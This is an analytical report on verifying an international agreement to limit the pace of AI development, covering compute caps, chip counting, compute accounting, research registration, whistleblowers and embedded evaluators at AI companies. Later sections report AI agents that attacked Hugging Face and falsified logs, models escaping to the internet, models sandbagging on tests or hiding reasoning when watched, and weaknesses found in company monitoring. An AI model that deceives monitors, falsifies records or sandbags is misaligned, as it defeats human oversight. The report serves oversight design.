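A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own progress, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the test for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, also want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because they think people might be unable to control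 even a perfectly aligned system if they can't understand it.

A model has little opportunity to cheat on perplexity, because it is only predicting text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into fragments of different lengths. If one company's model gives each correct fragment a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. If a second company's fragments are half as long and its model predicts the same passage equally well, each correct fragment has a probability of one half and the perplexity is 2. Inspectors could correct for this by measuring per character instead of per fragment, but they would also need every company to use the same text. OpenAI calculates its figures on its internal code,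 so outsiders cannot check them.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap, because a company could use post-training to make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Amodei reasonably welcomed the measure as a step toward a common standard, but a limit on perplexity alone would probably push companies toward methods whose gains it doesn't capture. OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it without permission.

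### Gan's comparison of the rules

Gan simulated what happens when a leading country adopts different rules while a follower six months behind keeps racing. One rule, a monthly risk ceiling, slows development just enough to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a fixed level and moves the freed compute into safety research. It resembles a capability gate that works perfectly. Another rule, a research lag, resembles a waiting period because researchers must use a model from a fixed number of months earlier. Gan also simulated compute floors, using the minimum shares for customers and safety research that the AI Futures Project suggested, which leave 5% of compute for capability research.

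If the follower did not exist, the ceiling would lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. With the follower racing, both rules make the world less safe than no rule at all:

| Rule in the leading country | Global chance of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower | Global chance if danger lasts until both countries reach F = 1 |
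|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Research lag | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers, no slowdown | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Compute floors: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |

The figures in the first two columns are calculated on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country reaches F = 1, perhaps because the winner can stop the other's program. The ceiling and the lag do badly because they slow the leader late in the range. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up when its models are most dangerous, and Gan assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole range. The results in the last column are much less encouraging for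 every rule, because the follower continues to F = 1 whatever the leader has done.

The percentages depend on Gan's assumption that unrestricted development carries a 75% risk, which is a scenario and not an estimate. The ranking also mixes the effect of slowing development with the effect of raising the safety share. The compute floors raise that share from 5% to 25%, which in Gan's table would lower the global risk from 80% to 57% even with no slowdown. When Gan kept safety research at 5% and chose the constant research share that most reduced the global risk, the risk was also 57%. A fairer test of a waiting period would combine it with the same 25% for safety.

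In Gan's simulations, the follower never waits, whatever the leader does, and the harm comes when the follower keeps racing while the leader slows down. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on a risk ceiling or a research lag in one country alone, at least when that country's lead is only six months. It is weak evidence against an agreement that holds both countries to the same rule.

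## Limits on compute and how to check them

A rule that binds two countries has to limit something each can measure in the other, and most proposals would limit compute. But a limit on compute could mean several different rules, which restrict different things.

### Four compute limits

| Limit on | What it slows | What it leaves free | What inspectors must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of one training run | The largest models | Experiments, the number of runs, better algorithms | How many operations each run used |
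| Total installed compute | Training, experiments and customer services alike | How owners divide their chips, better algorithms | How many chips exist and who has them |
| Yearly growth of installed compute | Expansion | Everything the existing chips can do, better algorithms | How many chips owners added |
| The share used for capability research | Experiments and training | Growth of the total, better algorithms | What each job was for |

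Proposed caps on the compute used in a training run differ by up to a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name such a cap. The lowest is 10^24 operations, in the halt agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, and the highest is 10^27. Frontier models in 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations to train, going by the comparison in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), so the lowest cap would have forbidden them all. Training compute has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If that continues, companies would reach the highest cap about two to three years after 2025.

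A cap on total installed compute also covers experiments and post-training, since they run on the same chips. But the owner can still move chips between uses. By Gan's square-root rule, a company that went from using half its chips for research to using all of them would progress about 41% faster without buying any more. The cap would also hold back services that nobody considers dangerous.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests limiting growth instead, by having the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centers each may add. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends on massive additions of capacity, so even this coarse rule would cause a significant delay. Gigawatts are fairly easy to check, but newer chips do more work per watt, so the agreement should also account for the chips' performance. A limit on additions would preserve the lead of whichever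 country had more chips at the start.

A limit on the share of compute used for research targets the dangerous activity most directly and lets companies keep serving customers. Gan's scenario showed that this limit has to tighten as a company's total compute grows. It is also the only one of these limits that requires inspectors to know why a company ran a job.

### The leak through better algorithms

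Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so their yearly growth factors multiply. If the physical compute behind frontier models grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If an agreement freezes physical compute, effective compute still grows threefold a year. The freeze cuts the number of doublings per year by a little over half.

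To hold effective compute to one doubling a year, regulators would have to change the cap each year by this factor:

2 ÷ (yearly gain from algorithms)

Current central estimates of the gain run from about 3x to about 6x a year, so regulators would have to divide the cap by between 1.5 and 3 every year. The differences soon become large:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after three years under a fixed cap | Cap after three years if effective compute may double yearly |
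|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.4 times the start | 237% of the start |
| 3x | 27 times | 30% |
| 6x | 216 times | 4% |

The table includes a 1.5x row because the estimates are very uncertain. Barnett takes the threefold figure from Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models in 2024. They estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5x a year. Whitfill has argued that correcting for bias in the data may cut the total by about a factor of ten, lowering the average to 2x. Regulators could then leave the cap where it was.

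*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates by looking for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute than any before them. This check is more relevant to regulators, but there were too few suitable models to show whether progress is the same at small and large scales, which a regulator who capped compute would need to know.

### How much compute research needs

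A compute cap would be more effective if it also slowed the research that improves algorithms. Barnett found, in the analysis that Scher cites, that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s. He listed 36 pretraining innovations and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would also have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

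Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no operations. They were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to show that they worked. Some still needed many chips at once. By Barnett's figures, one method for spreading a model over many chips took hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A cap on hardware might catch such work, which a cap on total operations would miss.

His figures cover only published successes. They exclude failed experiments, later tests at full scale, post-training and whatever the closed companies discovered, so the total compute used was higher. Compute needs are also growing, with the number of operations rising about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a significant amount of compute. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably.

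Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a different reason to expect more from a cap, though they weren't replying to Barnett. They removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together with estimates from other papers, their tests explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found. A 100-fold gain over the same eleven years averages only about 1.5x a year.

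Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes whose value rises with scale. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. When the researchers extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain, counted in doublings. But the largest network in these tests had only 29 million adjustable values, so the figures for frontier scale depend heavily on extrapolation.

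Both findings can be true. The transformer's inventors worked on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of one H100's capacity, and their design became far more valuable once companies had large clusters to run it on. A compute cap would probably not stop a small team from having such an idea. It would delay people in learning how good the idea was and deny companies much of the benefit while the cap lasted. A country that left the agreement could then gain that benefit quickly.

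Researchers would also adapt. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have been suited to large scale because companies kept adding compute. Under a lasting limit, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories do now. Barnett expects something similar. A regulator should not assume that algorithms will keep improving 3x a year under a cap, or that progress will fall to the small-scale rate that Gundlach and colleagues found. Measuring the algorithmic gain each year and adjusting the cap would be safer than writing a fixed schedule into the treaty.

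### Counting chips

Any compute limit needs a reliable count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking into three tasks: keeping new chips from going to unmonitored owners, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure monitored chips aren't used for forbidden work.

New chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to a monitored data center. If a factory refused, the parties could try to halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build today.

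Chips that companies sold before the agreement are harder to trace. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, which auditors would compare with the compute each country declares. Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owner, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

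Governments with legal power over chip sellers could surely count chips more accurately than that. But even a 1% error in the world total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for a very large hidden project. A good count would narrow the search for hidden data centers, but the search would still be necessary.

Each country would then declare its data centers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposal called Plan A, under which chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop the chips at any time. This power would make cheating much riskier, but it would also let either government shut down the other's AI services during an unrelated crisis.

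Inspectors could start with simpler methods, such as counting the chips in a declared data center and installing cameras to make sure none leave (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A later system might have each chip report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers from the server. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key, and the method would fail if the owner could extract that key and use it elsewhere.

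### Finding undeclared data centers

Satellites can find the largest data centers without the owner's help, mainly because their cooling equipment looks unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller facilities increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings.

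Electricity records have a similar limit. There are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check individually. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much.

How much these gaps matter depends on the limit. The following figures assume that each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second:

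| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Chance of finding them from outside | Time for a run of 10^24 operations | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner is hiding them | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Poor | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A pace limit is easier to verify than a halt in one respect, at least at first, because small hidden clusters matter less. Under a halt that capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP, even 100 hidden chips could eventually produce a forbidden model. Under a pace limit that still allowed runs of 10^26 FLOP, the owner of 1,000 hidden chips would gain little by training on them directly. This advantage would shrink if regulators lowered the cap over time. If they divided it by 1.5 to 3 every year, the same hidden cluster would be between 5 and 81 times as large relative to the cap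 after four years.

The owner could also use hidden chips for research and apply the resulting methods at a declared data center. The final training run would then look lawful to anyone who counted only its operations. Barnett projects that 1,000 H100s would be enough to develop the median innovation of 2028.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as limits tighten. They can't rule out that a government could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their threshold of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Informants and financial records would also help, although a smaller project employs fewer people who might talk. If factory controls worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement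 began, because no new chips could enter unmonitored buildings afterward.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data center records every job, inspectors verify the records, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. For example, a data center with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million are enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations at the same 40% efficiency. That is five times the largest training run permitted under the halt agreement. Under a pace limit of 10^26 operations, it is one twentieth of the largest permitted run, though still enough for a great deal of research.

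Inspectors can check the record by rerunning randomly chosen parts of jobs and comparing the results. If 1% of the recorded jobs are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, but inspectors who draw a new sample every month would have a 97% chance of finding one within a year. Random checks therefore work well against long-running deception but less well against a short project that finishes after only a few samples.

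To run a job again, inspectors need its code and data, which may be among a company's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a scheme meant to protect these secrets in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Engineers would build simple hardware only for verification and install it in each country's data centers. The countries would also create a jointly verified data center, which both had examined and could trust to check sensitive material without revealing it. In the kind of check that Scher and Thiergart describe, the inspecting country would learn whether a job matched its record but would not see the code.

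The hardest part is probably persuading both governments to trust the joint data center. Each would worry that the other had built a weakness into the chips or software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to do without a chip that both trust. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between chips. The data center's owner would keep each record, and the inspecting country would get only its hash, a short code computed from the record. If the inspectors later asked for a record, the owner couldn't substitute a false one, because its hash wouldn't match. An isolated system would examine the record, and each country would check the results on processors it had made itself.

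The draft sets a target for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design relies on a cheating government wanting to remain undetected, since one failed attempt could expose it. But a software error or a faulty chip could also cause a mismatch. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, with the owner revealing more at each stage until the cause was clear. Otherwise a malfunction might end the treaty, or a cheater might dismiss real evidence as a malfunction.

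### Why lawful work makes this harder

Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on monitored chips to hold up better than the search for hidden ones, partly because inspectors who can't tell what a data center is doing can always switch it off. This makes sense for a halt. Under a pace limit, however, switching off a data center would stop work that the agreement explicitly allows, and a government that faced this every time a check was inconclusive would soon leave the agreement. Inspectors therefore have to recognize forbidden work while large amounts of similar permitted work continue around it.

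Several good tools for verifying a halt lose much of their value under a pace limit, because companies would still be allowed to train new models on some of their chips and inspectors couldn't apply the tools everywhere. One such tool, which Scher and Thiergart favor, is limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data center. They could still answer customers' questions efficiently but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Another tool, which Scher lists, is restricting chips to approved models.

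A company could make verification easier by running its customer services in data centers with slow outside connections and doing all its training in others. Inspectors could then measure the research share largely by counting chips, and to convert a service center, the company would have to rewire it in view of the cameras.

The separation would break down as AI systems did more of the research. An AI agent that improves a company's training code runs in almost the same way as one that improves a customer's accounting software. Both count as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Post-training also includes a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt tasks before anyone can grade its attempts. A company could therefore stay within a strict limit on training while using its service chips for most of the work of designing the next model. Running a job again would confirm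 what the company had run, but often wouldn't show what the job was for.

AI Frontiers suggests auditing the jobs that use the most compute and checking whether each is capability research. This would probably catch a large forbidden training run, but it would work less well against thousands of small experiments. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for much more detailed evidence, identifying every pass of data through a model, because its author doubts that a total number of operations or a ratio of training to inference can expose secret development. Inspectors would then have far more evidence, but they would still need a definition of capability research that two rival governments could apply to it and get the same answer.

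Negotiators could limit total compute or its growth, so that inspectors would not have to judge what the compute is used for. But hospitals and schools would then compete with AI researchers for the same capped supply of chips. A company could also quietly move chips from serving customers to research without breaking the limit. A reasonable first agreement might limit the growth of total compute and require companies to report the share they use for research, then limit that share once inspectors had learned to measure it.

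### What is ready now

Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume conditions that make this harder, including rapid algorithmic progress and training that companies can spread over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. That makes the result more convincing, although nobody has built the full system. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI crosses the whole range of F in 18 months, less than a third of those five years.

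Scher and Thiergart likewise found in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. They estimated that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test one type of secure processor that would sit beside an existing AI chip and monitor it. Small trials have begun since then. Amodo is building a pilot that repeats computations from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures as well as the successes. These trials will show whether the components work, but they are far smaller than a national network of data centers, and the hardware doesn't belong to a hostile government.

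Progress on verification is slow partly because so few people work on it. IFP reported in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical verification, even by an optimistic count. It warned that without better tools, an agreement to pace AI might become an agreement to pause it, since governments could rely only on blunt measures such as shutting down data centers. IFP wants the US government to help build a fully verifiable data center and to sponsor a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team's cheating. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than companies spend on the data centers themselves.

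AI Frontiers argues that governments could place human inspectors inside AI companies now, without waiting for new verification technology. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can read a company's plans and talk to its staff would also have a much better chance of finding out what a computing job was for, which chip counts and repeated computations do not show.

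## Making research visible to inspectors

An agreement that limits the pace of AI research needs inspectors who can see the research itself. Two companies can use identical sets of chips for the same number of hours while one improves its models twice as fast because its researchers have better ideas. A chip count would not reveal this difference. Some of the best ideas also come from experiments too small to detect from outside.

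After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The data on unreleased models ruled that out, so inspectors who tested only released models could have missed the acceleration. But even with inside access, METR's range of likely answers ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which is far too wide to show that a company had slightly exceeded a limit.

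### Three levels of transparency

Companies can open their research to their own government, to a rival's inspectors or to everyone:

| Level | Who sees the research | What it can establish | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a regulator | The company's own government | Whether the company obeys domestic law | Little, if the regulator keeps secrets |
| Access for a rival's inspectors | Officials from the other country | Whether the country is keeping the agreement | Methods, plans and weak points, to a rival |
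| Open publication | Everyone | Whether the published claims hold up | Whatever the company publishes, to every developer, including those outside the agreement |

Disclosure is the easiest to arrange, but it proves little to another country, because a government that wanted its companies to cheat could receive accurate reports and keep quiet about them. The European Union already requires companies to report serious AI incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that such duties begin only once a company knows about an incident. Anthropic had to search those 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet.

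Totals are more suitable for publication than methods. A company could publish the share of its compute that goes to research, as Cunningham and colleagues want, without revealing how it trains its models. An agreement could combine several levels of disclosure. The public would see the totals, a rival's inspectors would check a sample of the work behind them, and only the home regulator would see full details.

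### Checks for permitted research

Scher catalogs 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, from sting operations to monitoring chip factories. He wrote the catalog for a halt, under which inspectors need only show that someone is doing frontier research. Under a pace limit, much of that research is legal, so inspectors have to show that it is going too fast or that a company has hidden it. Several of the mechanisms could still work.

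Registering research in advance would give inspectors a plan to compare a company's work with. Before starting a project, researchers would file its purpose, methods and expected compute use. Officials would check the plan against the company's allowance and approve it, ask questions or refuse it. Afterwards the company would report what it had run. Scher expects registration to prevent mostly accidental breaches, since a cheater would try to get around it. But any unregistered project would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove what a cheater's project was for. This is more useful under a pace limit than under a halt, because legal and illegal research would look much the same under a pace limit.

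American ethics boards already review studies on people before they start, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials. Both kinds of review are much too slow for AI research, in which a team may try several ideas in a day. Researchers also can't always predict where a project will lead. A project to make safety tests cheaper might also make training cheaper, so companies would have to amend a project's plan when its purpose changed.

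Resident auditors would work inside the company and check that its projects matched the register. They could pick a computing job at random, ask for the plan behind it and talk to the people who ran it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a research laboratory is supposed to do something new, unlike a power plant, which does much the same thing every day. An auditor who couldn't have done the research would struggle to judge it, and Scher estimates that only some tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI.

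In AI-assisted code review, an AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and, to protect the company's secrets, tell inspectors only about apparent breaches. Scher considers this difficult because inspectors need proof that the review covers everything, and they need to know that nobody has tricked the AI system and that it isn't sabotaging the review. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs, but finding treaty violations is a different task.

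False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code in a week, and 10 of them belong to forbidden work. If the reviewer catches 95% of the forbidden changes and wrongly flags 1% of the others, inspectors will get about 110 warnings, of which nine or ten are real. To check every warning, someone would have to read about 100 pieces of legitimate and possibly secret research each week.

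Scher especially values a related check, in which inspectors review large training runs for new methods, because a cheater may bring discoveries from a hidden laboratory into its declared data centers. New methods are legal under a pace limit, but inspectors could ask where each one came from. If a training run used a much more efficient method with no registered experiments behind it, the company would have to explain how it got the method. It might have an innocent explanation, such as finding the method in a published paper. A careful cheater could also register a few sham experiments to make it look as if the method was discovered there.

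Keeping records for inspection is easier than hosting auditors, and companies would probably object less. The company would save its meeting notes, code changes and computing logs, and hand over any that inspectors asked for. It could also file a hash of each day's records with the inspectors. A matching hash would prove that the records hadn't changed since the company filed the hash, but not that they were true, so inspectors would have to compare them with things the company can't easily fake, such as the products it releases.

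To test for unexplained capability gains, inspectors would predict how capable the finished model should be from the company's declared compute and methods, then test it and investigate any large surplus. Both the prediction and the test are subject to error. Suppose the declared work implies that capability has doubled, but tests put it at 2.5 times its earlier level, 25% above the prediction. If the test has a standard error of 15% and the prediction has an independent one of 20%, the combined error is 25%, and an honest company would show a surplus at least that large about one time in six. Scher notes that researchers are still bad at predicting what a given amount of development will produce, and that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. He would use such a result only as a reason to investigate further.

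Whistleblowers could reveal projects that no inspector knows to look for. An agreement would give them a secure and preferably anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and perhaps a reward. Scher models this on the American program for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If the cheater is a government, however, there may be no penalty to share, and the informant may have to flee. Scher therefore suggests offering asylum to informants and their whole families. Registering projects would also help whistleblowers, because a junior engineer may not know whether her company is exceeding its allowance but could easily learn that her project isn't on the register.

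A tip is useful only if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and that country can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. An AI agreement with the same right might work better if it also required a few such inspections every year, so that demanding one would not amount to an accusation.

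Scher thinks whistleblower channels are straightforward to set up, and other industries have long experience with resident auditors and records. Nobody appears to have tested AI code review, rapid registration or tests for unexplained gains for verifying an international agreement.

### When AI systems do most of the research

A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, but Scher points out that it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research. This would weaken whistleblowing more than other ways of detecting secret work, because fewer people would know about the project. If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99% with 500 people, about 40% with 50, and about 5% with five. AI systems might also report wrongdoing, but a government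 that ran a secret project could train them not to.

Registration might become stricter, since the software that runs a data center could refuse any job without an approved plan. AI agents could write these plans in seconds, but they could also write thousands a day, so officials would have to let other AI systems approve most of them.

Resident auditors would spend less time questioning people and more time reading what AI agents had written. Inspectors could monitor everything an AI agent wrote, which few human researchers would tolerate. Scher proposes software that scans models' instructions, tool use and answers for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covered every chip would be much harder, and models or their users could disguise the work. Models may also write down less of their reasoning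 when they know someone is reading it, as GPT-6 Astra did.

The amount of code would also grow. Anthropic's engineers already merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the company in the earlier example went from 10,000 changes a week to 80,000 and its reviewer were no more accurate, false warnings would rise from 100 a week to 800.

Records would need protection from the AI systems themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified logs, and METR warned in October that companies should guard the tools that record AI behavior as closely as other critical security systems. A company could send its logs to a separate machine that agents can't write to. This would also make the records more useful to inspectors if the company didn't control the machine alone.

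Tests for unexplained gains would be less affected than the other checks, because they measure the result regardless of who did the work. A government could still train a model to recognize tests and perform badly on them.

### Inspecting a whole company

Choussat and Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers, argue that the United States and China could avoid most of the complicated verification methods by agreeing to what they call whole-lab inspection. Inspectors from both countries could walk around frontier AI companies and their data centers, examine hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use.

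Whole-lab inspection would mainly enforce limits on automated AI research. Inspectors could restrict how long AI agents work without a person, watch how much compute the company gives its own agents, and make sure no AI system starts a training run or approves a release. They could also measure how much a model gains from post-training and allow large gains only in chosen fields, such as medicine.

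Many of these limits suit inspection because the evidence is a number in a log, but the numbers can mislead. A company with a four-hour limit on unsupervised AI work could have someone press a button every four hours without reading anything. Inspectors would have to check that a person had reviewed the work, which is much harder to confirm from a log.

AI Frontiers claims that none of this needs new technology, partly because AI companies already record so much of what their employees do. This is right for getting started. An agreement could place inspectors in laboratories within months, and they would probably notice a large forbidden training run. A company with thousands of employees would also find it very difficult to fake its messages, code and logs consistently enough to withstand inspectors' questions.

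The claim is much weaker for research that AI systems do. Six people who each read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 670 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. Sampling doesn't solve this when violations are rare. If one transcript in a million shows a violation, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. AI Frontiers expects inspectors to use AI agents to do the reading, so verification would depend partly on how good those agents are.

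Outside researchers tried this after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Better models will presumably help, but inspectors don't yet have the technology to read everything.

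Inspectors would also depend on monitoring systems that belong to the company. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. The weaknesses existed even though both companies presumably wanted their monitoring to work. A government trying to defeat the monitoring would have far more opportunities, since it could replace a log before any inspector saw it.

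Whole-lab inspection also can't reach an undeclared laboratory. AI Frontiers would rely on chip records to find one, but these may leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The proposal is therefore a reasonable way to start an agreement between governments that mostly intend to keep it, but it would be less reliable against a government willing to run a separate secret program.

### What companies have allowed so far

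Rival governments have never inspected each other's AI laboratories. The closest thing in practice is the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in September. They are meant to report incidents and assess a company's training process as well as its finished models.

METR already had some experience of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff more non-public information and editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. METR has also disagreed with a company that gave it access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because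 a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence.

The evaluator METR has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

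METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though the company says it will generally try to share it when an assessment requires it. This exclusion matters little for most safety work but would be a serious gap under a pace limit, because AI progress can come from new architectures, such as the transformer.

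OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, compares the terms of all four:

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to and may withhold information |
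| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Assess alignment | Terms to be agreed, but narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behavior by studying the inside of the model | "Deep access", with few details |

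This is much less than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI seems to be retreating from its promise. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it was and wasn't allowed to do, so outsiders can at least judge how far to trust its findings.

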